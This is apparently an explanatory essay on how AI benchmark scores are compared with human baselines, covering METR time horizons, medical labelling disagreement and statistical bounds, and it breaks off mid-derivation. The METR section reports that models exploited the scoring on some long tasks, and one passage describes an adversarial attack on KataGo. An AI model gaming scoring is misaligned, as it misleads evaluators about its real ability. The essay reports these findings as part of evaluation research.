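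*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examines how the human scores on SuperGLUE, a benchmark for natural language understanding (NLU), were obtained. The best systems outscored people on six of the ten tasks, but the systems answered every question, while on most tasks people answered a random 100. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, that was 3% of the test.

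A sample this small leaves a wide margin of error. If people get a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% margin is roughly

±1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

People scored 89.0% on 100 BoolQ questions, which gives a margin of error of about six points either way. The best system scored 92.4%, which is within that margin, so its lead could easily be due to chance in which questions people received.

Tedeschi and colleagues found other problems too:

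- The scoring differed from task to task. Most of the human scores were majority votes, but for one task the researchers averaged individual scores. In the first version of SQuAD, they took one worker's answer as the human attempt and marked it against the answers of other workers, which probably made people look worse than they were.
- Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour where the researchers disclosed it. The lowest rate was for a task on which systems had a clear lead. On another task, where the pay is unknown, people got 18.2% of simple true-or-false judgements wrong.
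- Some of the official answers were wrong. One answer key accepts "mass of the object" as a cause of changes in motion and rejects "the object's mass".
- Some systems had learned accidental patterns in the data. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a program could do surprisingly well without reading the first sentence, because the people who wrote the questions tended to use words such as "not" in the false ones.

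Some of these choices favoured people. A majority vote of five workers is harder to beat than a typical worker, and SuperGLUE's human baseline included only workers who had done well in a practice round. The experiments were too poor to show whether the systems or people were better, so Tedeschi and colleagues reject the claim that the systems were superhuman but don't claim the reverse.

### What a fair baseline needs

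People and models should answer the same questions, with the same instructions and examples. Even then, a model that has trained on thousands of similar questions has an advantage, since it will have learned the test's conventions, such as how long an answer should be. Some practice with feedback would give people a comparable chance to learn them.

The model and the people must also have the same tools and time, or the report must state how they differ. Burnell and colleagues ask for equal access to external tools, but they also want to test an AI system with whatever tools its developer has built in. They acknowledge that this is awkward, because psychologists normally take calculators away from people during a test, and a person with a calculator is in some sense a more capable system. Comparing a model that can run code with a person who has a pencil is legitimate, as long as nobody describes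 it as a comparison of reasoning alone.

The participants must have the relevant skill and a reason to try, and there must be enough of them. Asking more questions can't make up for having too few people. If five people take a very long test and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin of error for the average of the group they represent is about 12 points either way, because another five people might have scored higher or lower. A published margin calculated only from the number of questions will be too narrow.

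A reader can check these things only if the researchers disclose them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, after consulting 23 experts. For a human baseline, a developer should describe:

- who took part and how the researchers recruited them
- how well they did, with statistics, and how their test differed from the model's
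- how the researchers got people to perform at their best.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers reporting, not the quality of the test, so a developer could comply fully by describing a bad baseline in detail. That would still be better than claiming that a model is "above human average" without saying which humans.

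A comparison can also be unfair because it tests an outdated model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. The typical paper used a model well behind the best one available at the time of the test, and the gap was growing. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on. A finding that people beat a model may therefore be true of the model and settings tested but already false of a better model. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change.

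### Matched trials in AppSci-Bench

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tried to put people and a model in the same position. The task is to build an AI agent, a program that works on its own, for a business. The builder questions a simulated customer who reveals details only when asked, explores the company's data, then writes and tests the agent. The agent receives a score from 0 to 1 on a hidden set of new cases.

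Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. The table compares them with the average of three successful attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The last row averages the seven tasks.

| Agent to build | Weaker human attempt | Stronger human attempt | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checking | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Records of customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
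| Compliance review | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Slide presentations | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answers from customer records | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

On average, the model beats the weaker human attempt and loses to the stronger one. Two people per task are too few to show which attempt is closer to what a typical professional would achieve. The comparison also slightly favors the model because it counts only the model's successful builds, and a build that fails outright is worth nothing to a customer.

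The people could also use Claude Code, a programming assistant, running the same Opus 4.8. The table therefore compares a model working alone with a person directing that model, and the person with the model did better on six of the seven tasks. One likely reason is that people asked better questions. They drew out 83% of the customer's requirements, while Claude Opus 5, the best of the models at this, drew out 65%. Across all the models, asking more questions was associated with better results, but the link mostly disappeared when Srivastava and colleagues compared models of similar strength.

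### A scale based on the world's population

A score of 80% on one test can't be compared with 80% on another, because one may have harder questions. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to grade every question by how many people in the world could answer it. If *p* is the share of the world's population who would succeed, the question's difficulty is

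*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

With a base *B* of 10, each step up in level makes success ten times rarer. One person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and only one in a thousand can answer a question at level 3. The team fits the base separately for each ability so that a level means the same thing for reasoning as for knowledge.

Nobody has tested the whole world, so *p* is an estimate. Romero and colleagues started with published results from five sources, including PISA and TIMSS, two international programmes of school tests. They gave a language model each question, a description of the people who took the test, the share who got it right, and a description of the world's population. The model estimated how that population would do, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

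Suppose 60% of a group of 15-year-olds answer a question correctly, and the model estimates that 20% of people worldwide would. With a base of 10, the level is 0.70. If the true figure were 40%, the level would be 0.40. An error of this size looks modest on a logarithmic scale, but it matters when judging whether a model is above or below the typical person.

To check the method, the team had the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, then compared the predictions with the real results. They report that the best versions of the prompt produced low errors and that the predictions mostly preserved the order of difficulty. This supports extrapolating between groups that took the tests. It gives weaker support for the last step, extrapolating to people who have not taken such tests, and the language model probably has the least information about people who write least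 online.

Another limit of the scale is that few people may be able to answer a question even when it isn't hard. For example, everyone in a village may know the mayor's name, but very few people elsewhere do. A high level in knowledge may therefore only mean that a model has read a great deal. Romero and colleagues do find that current models rank higher against people in knowledge than in other abilities.

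The scale also has an upper limit. If only one person alive could answer a question, its level would be about 9.9 with a base of 10. If nobody could, *p* would be zero and the formula would give no finite level. The scale can therefore show that a model is beyond almost everyone, but not how far a model is beyond everyone.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long human experts take to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of expert work, that the model should complete half the time. Most of the tasks are in software.

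The calculation begins with people, whom METR times on the tasks. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore three hours, so the choice between 50% and 80% greatly affects how capable the model sounds.

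Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, and its horizon was about 12 hours, as Ajeya Cotra of METR recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 95% interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge it, and for many of the long ones METR had guessed the human time rather than measured it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

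Those figures are for a model from early 2026. As of October, METR listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Ten more months at the same doubling time would multiply the horizon by about five, to some 60 hours, but that is an extrapolation, not a measurement.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some experts fail. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow throughout, the horizons could be off by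 a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The analysis and the model's behavior can also distort the comparison. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve-fitting that cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

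Multiplying the time a task takes people by ten does not always make it harder for models by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

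Even an exact horizon would not show that a model is better than people, because the calculation uses how long people took when they finished a task, not how often they finished. A model with a 12-hour horizon is expected to complete half of the tasks that take experts 12 hours. Another expert might complete more than half of them, in which case the model would be less reliable, though possibly much faster and cheaper.

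In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). This round includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were asked to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a model with a long time horizon on software tasks won't necessarily do well at work that depends on judgement, where answer keys are also least reliable.

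### Better on average, or every time?

A model can score higher than people on average and still fail in ways that people wouldn't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 136 simple questions, each with three close variants. For example, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

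Each model answered every version six times. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the chance that four of them chosen at random are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A model that is right five times out of six has an average of 83%, but its chance of four correct answers is only 5/15, or 33%. Kelly and colleagues multiply this figure across the four versions of a question, so the model gets full credit only if all 16 answers would be right.

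| Model | Average accuracy | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Small differences in average accuracy become large ones when every answer has to be right. The pattern of errors also matters. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because it tends to fail the same few questions on every attempt. Users can handle these failures more easily than random ones, as long as somebody knows which questions the model fails.

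Four people also answered each original question, once each and without tools. They averaged 90.8%, below all five models in the table, even though both criteria for selecting the questions favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong and that at least three of the four people had got right. On the full set of 315 candidate questions, people had averaged 80.3%.

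The experiment cannot test the usual assumption that people are more dependable than models, because Kelly and colleagues did not ask the human participants the same question four times or give them the variants. If a person's errors were random slips at the measured rate, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would be about 21%, far below the figure for any model in the table. But people's errors are surely not all random, and someone who cares about the result can check their work.

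The mix of questions also affects the result of the comparison. People were most accurate on questions about pictures (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones (76%). Models showed the opposite pattern, with 83% on pictures and 98% on mathematics. The two sets of questions were not identical, so only the order of the question types can be compared, but that order implies that more picture questions would favor people and more mathematical ones would favor models.

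Go has a more dramatic example of how a program can be better than people on average but not dependably. KataGo learned mainly by self-play, like AlphaGo Zero, and plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though amateurs could beat the new program.

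The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding it. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones. People can learn the attack, and one strong amateur used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play. Later versions of KataGo were trained against the attack, but researchers found variations that still worked.

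Self-play probably missed the weakness because a copy of the program had the same blind spot and so never exploited it. KataGo's results against professionals still show that it is superhuman against opponents who play to win in the ordinary way, as nearly everyone does. They do not establish this for opponents who have studied its faults. That gap hardly matters in a board game, but it would matter a great deal for a model that screens bank transfers for fraud, because fraudsters have every reason to look for a similar weakness.

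### Should beating people be the target?

In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers' tendency to treat a problem as solved when a machine working alone outscores a person working alone. They argue that because developers build what benchmarks reward, this comparison steers developers towards systems that replace workers, with the risk of lower wages and greater inequality. It also gives developers little reason to work on abilities that matter in a colleague, such as asking good questions, admitting uncertainty and helping other people learn.

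Kulveit and colleagues prefer to measure what people and AI systems achieve together. They propose measuring the quality of the joint result, the effect on the person (including what they learn and whether they trust the system to the right degree), and how smoothly the two work together. They cite an experiment in which making a model as accurate as possible on its own could make the team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the model would be wrong.

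One objection to studies with human partners is that they take weeks, while a benchmark with stored answers can test a new model overnight. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing the model alone first, then with simulated people, and saving real participants for systems that are close to release. They concede that simulated people are a poor substitute, since current ones underrepresent fatigue, emotion and bias. Another objection is that the link between benchmarks and wages is speculative. Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate work whatever researchers measure, so better benchmarks might change less than the argument implies.

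Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of models on their own, and give self-driving cars as a case that needs them. A claim that a model exceeds people also requires such tests, because the joint score of a person and a model doesn't show how much each contributed. But a growing number of professionals work with a model, so comparisons with unaided experts will increasingly reflect a way of working that few employers would choose. The stronger attempts in AppSci-Bench also suggest that an expert with a model is harder to outperform than one without.

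## What does a score mean when experts disagree?

A model's score depends on which answers the test counts as correct. The rules of Go determine who won, but in medicine developers often have only the opinions of doctors to grade against, and doctors disagree a lot. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a finding that pathologists' readings of breast biopsies agree 75% of the time overall, and only 48% of the time for one borderline category.

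The reference label is the answer that a test counts as correct. The true label is the answer that is actually correct, which may be unknown to everyone. A score measures only how well a model matches the reference labels, so it is hard to interpret when experts disagree about what those labels should be.

### Turning votes into one answer

The CheXpert dataset, introduced in *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), contains chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and its test set covers 500 patients. According to *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021), eight radiologists separately reviewed each patient's images and marked each of 14 findings as "present", "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" or "absent". The organisers counted the first two answers as yes and the last two as no. The majority vote of five of the radiologists became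 the reference label, and the other three served as the human baseline.

If three of the five answer "uncertain likely" and two answer "absent", the reference label is yes, even though nobody was sure the finding was there. The label is also yes if all five answer "present", so a model that outputs "no" loses the same credit in both cases.

Published data sometimes doesn't show which expert gave which answer. SCIN, a public collection of photographs people took of their own skin, gives three dermatologists' diagnoses as one list. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares models with individual dermatologists, so the list had to be split by dermatologist. Each dermatologist had listed diagnoses from most to least confident, so a rise in confidence suggested the start of another dermatologist's diagnoses. The split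 matters because a dermatologist whose own vote helped set the reference label would have an unfair advantage over the model.

### Why experts disagree

Some disagreements come from mistakes in the reference answers. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) points out that one medical test gives the glossopharyngeal nerve as the nerve for chewing, when the right answer is the trigeminal nerve. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited 1,047 reference labels in MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, and found 279 (27%) that at least four of five AI reviews flagged as suspicious. Physicians confirmed the error in all seven reviews they carried out, which supports the flags, though the sample is small. Individual experts are also inconsistent. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the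 same borderline biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Other disagreements arise because the question leaves out necessary information. A physician who reviewed questions for *Medmarks* (2026) found one that depended on a heart tracing that the test didn't include. Experts answering it have to guess what the tracing showed and may guess differently.

A question can also have more than one defensible answer. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two clinicians answered difficult questions from MedQA, a dataset modeled on the US medical licensing exam. When both disagreed with the answer key, either they or the key might have been wrong, or their British training might have differed from the American practice that the exam assumes.

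A majority vote treats all three causes alike, although they need different responses. Reviewers can correct a mistake or supply a missing tracing, but further checking won't reduce two defensible answers to one. The cause can also be hard to identify. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), at least three American physicians rechecked every question in MedQA's test set. When a panel of three had to be unanimous, it found that 3.8% of the questions lacked information, 2.9% probably had a wrong label, and 0.7% had several correct answers. When a simple majority was enough, the share of questions to discard rose to as much as 20.9%.

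Borgohain and Mariathas compared the causes using HealthBench, in which physicians judge whether a chatbot's reply to a health question meets a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. For part of the data, a separate group of physicians had classified the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
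| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing or unclear information more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. That may be because the physicians were grading replies instead of treating patients. Two doctors who would choose different treatments can still agree that a good reply should mention both. The result may not carry over to tests in which experts choose a diagnosis. These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

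### A coin-toss model of expertise

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, offer a simple way to predict how disagreement affects scores. Assume that the reference label is a majority vote and that each expert sides with the majority with probability *p*. Another expert of the same kind then has an expected accuracy of *p*. If the items are independent, the probability that this expert gets at least *r* of *N* items right is

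*P*(*X* ≥ *r*) = Σₖ C(*N*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *r* to *N*

If an expert has probability *p* = 0.6 of matching the label on each item, they should get about 60 of 100 items right, and their chance of reaching 80 is about one in 60,000. At *p* = 0.9, that chance is more than 99%. A low score may therefore reflect disagreement among the people who labeled the items rather than the test-taker's lack of skill. On yes-or-no questions with *p* = 0.5, an expert's expected score is 50%, the same as for random guessing, so the test cannot distinguish an expert from someone who guesses.

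The probability *p* differs from the agreement rate, which is the share of items on which two labellers give the same answer. If two experts each give the more popular of two answers with probability 0.6, they agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of items.

In practice, Elangovan and colleagues estimate *p* from the votes, which is unreliable when there are few votes. When five radiologists answer yes or no, at least three always give the same answer, so the estimate can never fall below 0.6, even for an image on which radiologists in general are evenly divided.

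*p* also does not limit how well a program can score. Suppose that for every image in a test, 60% of all radiologists would give one answer and 40% the other (*p* = 0.6). If five radiologists vote, the more common answer wins 68% of the time. A sixth radiologist matches the winning answer only 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.32), while a program that always gives the more common answer matches it 68% of the time. The program scores higher than the typical radiologist because it predicts what radiologists tend to say, whether or not they are right. Elangovan and colleagues write that at *p* = 0.6 the expected accuracy is 60% for both people and machines, but that holds only for a machine whose answers vary as an expert's do.

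### Rare conditions and the F1 score

Many medical tests report an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are positive according to the reference labels, and recall is the share of positive cases that get flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a fraction *m* of the cases is positive, the coin-toss model predicts

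F1 = 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*)

If an expert with *p* = 0.9 reads 1,000 X-rays, 10 of which show a rare condition, the expert should find nine of the 10 but also flag 99 of the other 990. Precision is 9/108, or 8%, and F1 is 0.15, although the expert is right about 90% of the images. If half the images showed the condition, the same expert would have an F1 of 0.90. Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction, since someone who always answered no would be right about 99% of the original 1,000 X-rays.

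The formula assumes that experts are wrong equally often about positive and negative cases. Radiologists who know that a condition is rare will probably raise fewer false alarms than the formula implies.

### Chest X-rays

Elangovan and colleagues tested three Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, all since replaced by newer models, on CheXpert's 500 test cases. They grouped the images by how the five labelling radiologists had voted, then compared the models with the three other radiologists. Across the findings, these three radiologists matched the reference label 63% of the time after a 3–2 vote and 95% after a unanimous one, close to the 60% and 100% that the coin-toss model predicts.

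The effect is clearest for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The human figures are averages over the three radiologists.

| Labellers' vote | Images | F1: people | F1: Gemini 3 | F1: GPT-5.1 | Accuracy: people | Accuracy: Gemini 3 | Accuracy: GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
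| 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| All | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 93% | 72% | 72% |

The radiologists led the models by 22 points on F1 when the labellers were unanimous, but the models led by two or three points when the labellers split 3–2. The lead changed because the radiologists' F1 was 26 points lower on the split cases, while the models' F1 was about the same in both groups.

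The models' small lead on the contested images is not evidence of greater skill. There were only 50 of these images, and people were still ahead on accuracy. F1 does not count correct "no" answers, and the reference label was "yes" for 58% of these images. A program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.73, also higher than the radiologists' score.

A pooled score depends heavily on how many contested images a test contains. On all 500 images, people were 21 points more accurate than Gemini 3. If the test had instead contained 345 contested images and 50 unanimous ones, that lead would have been only nine points, even with the same human and model accuracy at each level of agreement.

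Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, is a more dramatic example but weaker evidence. Gemini 3's pooled F1 was 0.66, almost the same as the radiologists' 0.68. On the 162 images where the labellers were unanimous, it scored 0.35 and the radiologists scored 0.70. But only six of those images showed an enlarged heart. The published figures imply that the model found four of the six and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 156. Its accuracy was seven points below the radiologists' on these images and six points below overall, so most of the apparent drop in performance comes from using F1 for a rare finding.

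Comparisons between models also depend on whether the labellers agreed. Gemini 3 was better than Gemini 2.5 on images where they agreed, but seemed slightly worse on contested ones.

In 2019, Irvin and colleagues reported that a system they had trained on the Stanford X-rays outperformed all three radiologists on three of the same test's five findings, including cardiomegaly. For cardiomegaly, 142 of the 500 reference labels were decided by a 3–2 vote. The system may have been better than the radiologists at detecting the condition, or it may have been good at predicting the majority's opinion on images that individual radiologists found difficult.

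### A claim of superhuman medical reasoning

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment" for OpenAI's o1 models. *Science* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The revised version omits "superhuman" from the title and abstract but still reports that the model outperformed physicians in every experiment.

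The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two specialists in internal medicine and o1 each read what was known at three points in a patient's visit and listed up to five possible diagnoses. The table gives the share of lists that included the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
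|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Two other internal medicine physicians, who also co-wrote the paper, supplied the reference diagnoses. Each read the patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and they resolved their disagreements in person. They then graded the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

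The graders gave the same grade to 496 of 911 lists, or 54%. Brodeur and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.51, which they call moderate. Kappa can be low even when graders usually agree. In another experiment, physicians grading the model's test plans agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was 0.26. Nearly all the plans got the top grade, so chance alone would have produced a lot of agreement.

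The 54% may make the graders look more inconsistent than they were, because it counts a 4 and a 5 as a disagreement even though both are successes. It doesn't measure how often they disagreed about whether a list had succeeded, and the percentages in the table depend on that judgement. Their inconsistency probably didn't favour the model, since they answered "can't tell" for most lists when asked whether a person or an AI had written them. But it makes the size of the model's lead less certain. At triage, o1 succeeded with 51 patients and the better physician with 42, a lead of nine.

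The final diagnosis may also be the wrong target. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, argues in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026) that a doctor at triage looks first for conditions that could kill the patient. For chest pain, a list of five possible diagnoses may include a heart attack and leave out heartburn, even if heartburn is more likely. If the patient turns out to have heartburn, the list is scored as a failure even though it served its purpose. Panthagani would rather count the deadly conditions that each list missed. Brodeur and colleagues did something similar with 18 invented cases. The model typically named 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than the physicians did.

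Some of the other comparisons are weaker. On six older diagnostic cases, the model scored about 20 points higher than physicians using conventional resources, but the 95% interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, and the graders' kappa was 0.42. On five cases about managing a patient's care, the model's median score was 89%, the physicians' was 34%, and the graders' kappa was 0.71. But the physicians' scores came from an earlier study, so the graders did not compare the two sets of answers blind.

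The emergency experiment supports a narrower claim than the one in the original title. Given the same written notes, o1 was better than two internists at including the diagnosis that two of their colleagues later settled on, at least in the first two stages. Gustavo Carneiro, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. The comparison group was also small, with only two internists and no emergency doctors.

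### Alternatives to a single score

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement when experts don't score highly, and suggest a threshold of 80% for yes-or-no questions. A report should also give the number of votes per item, the number of items at each level and the share that are positive. This takes little extra work if the votes already exist, but many tests have too few votes per item. In HealthBench, 94% of cases have exactly two graders, so there is no majority when they disagree.

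Reporting scores by level of expert agreement can expose a weak model, but it is less useful for identifying a superhuman one. Where experts agree, they are usually right, so the model has little room to do better. If they are all wrong, a model that answers correctly loses credit. Where experts disagree, a model with better judgement than the majority also loses credit whenever it departs from the majority's answer.

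Researchers can instead score a model against the full spread of expert answers, as *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) proposes. Suppose three of five radiologists say yes. One model gives yes a probability of 60%, and another gives it 100%. If the reference label is yes, the squared error is 0.16 for the first model and 0 for the second, so the overconfident model scores better. If the reference is 0.6, the errors are reversed. This fits the argument in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) that a system should be suitably uncertain when a case is ambiguous. Borgohain and Mariathas add that keeping all the votes lets researchers distinguish a model that is plainly wrong from one that sides with a minority of physicians.

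Five votes give only a rough idea of the spread of opinion. If three of five radiologists say yes, the share of all radiologists who would say yes could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Elangovan and colleagues also warn that changing the metric doesn't solve the basic problem, because an expert's score can still fall to chance when disagreement is high. Because the target is still expert opinion, a model that predicts it perfectly reproduces the experts' shared mistakes. The spread also doesn't show whether the experts disagreed because of an error, a missing test result or a real choice between treatments.

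Later outcomes can provide a reference that doesn't depend on a vote. The follow-up visits in the Boston records partly served this purpose, since they could reveal an illness that nobody had recognised on the day. But outcomes often need interpretation too. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* notes that experts reach only moderate agreement even when they examine skin tissue under a microscope, which is dermatology's usual standard of proof.

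Many outcomes are also missing or misleading. Doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose scans look suspicious, so a cancer that both the doctors and the model overlooked may not enter the data for years. If a patient recovers after taking antibiotics for a suspected infection, that doesn't prove there was one. And when two treatments are both defensible, the patient's outcome shows how one of them turned out but not how the other would have.

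## Can people certify a model that is more accurate than they are?

When human labellers supply a test's answers, a model loses credit wherever it is right and they are wrong. Such a test therefore seems unable to show that a model is more accurate than the labellers.

A model can agree with two annotators more than they agree with each other, although many researchers have treated the annotators' agreement as the highest a model could reach with either of them. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed this with simulations in which a simple model learned from the labels of two noisy annotators. On new items, the model's average F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other, because the model had learned their shared rule without the noise.

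Closer agreement with people doesn't prove greater accuracy, because the model could be agreeing with their mistakes. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) tries to compare people and models by their accuracy against the true label, which nobody observes. It calculates an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is above the annotator's upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator, even though nobody knows which items either got right.

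### A ceiling for the annotators

Suppose *K* annotators label the same items. Let *a*ᵢ be annotator *i*'s unknown accuracy, and let *A*ᵢⱼ be the observed agreement rate between annotators *i* and *j*.

1. Two annotators who are both right must agree, because each item has only one true label. *A*ᵢⱼ is therefore at least the share of items that both get right.
2. Assume that annotators tend to be right about the same items. The share that both get right is then at least *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ, which is what it would be if their successes were independent.
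3. Average over all *K*² pairs, including each annotator paired with themselves. A self-pair always agrees, so its agreement rate of 1 is at least *a*ᵢ². The average of all the products *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ is the square of the annotators' average accuracy, *ā*.

Taking the square root gives the ceiling:

*ā* ≤ *U* = √[(1/*K*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ]

Including self-pairs, which match each annotator with themselves, makes the upper bound *U* looser, especially for small groups. If any two different annotators agree 60% of the time, *U* is 0.856 for three annotators, 0.825 for five and 0.800 for ten. Without the self-pairs, it would be √0.6, or 0.775, for a group of any size.

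Xu and colleagues use this tighter version for the confidence scores they report, but it can fail when annotators differ in skill. Suppose one annotator always answers yes-or-no questions correctly and another guesses. Their average accuracy is 75%, but they agree only half the time, so the tighter version gives a ceiling of √0.5, or about 71%. Including the self-pairs raises the ceiling to about 87%.

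### A floor for the model

The floor uses the model's agreement with the annotators' majority label, *L*. When the majority is right, the model is right exactly when it agrees. When the majority is wrong, agreeing is a mistake. Let *e* be the share of items that the majority gets wrong. On those items, let *c* be the share on which the model copies the majority's mistake and *q* the share on which it gives the true answer. Then

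model's accuracy = *L* − *e*(*c* − *q*)

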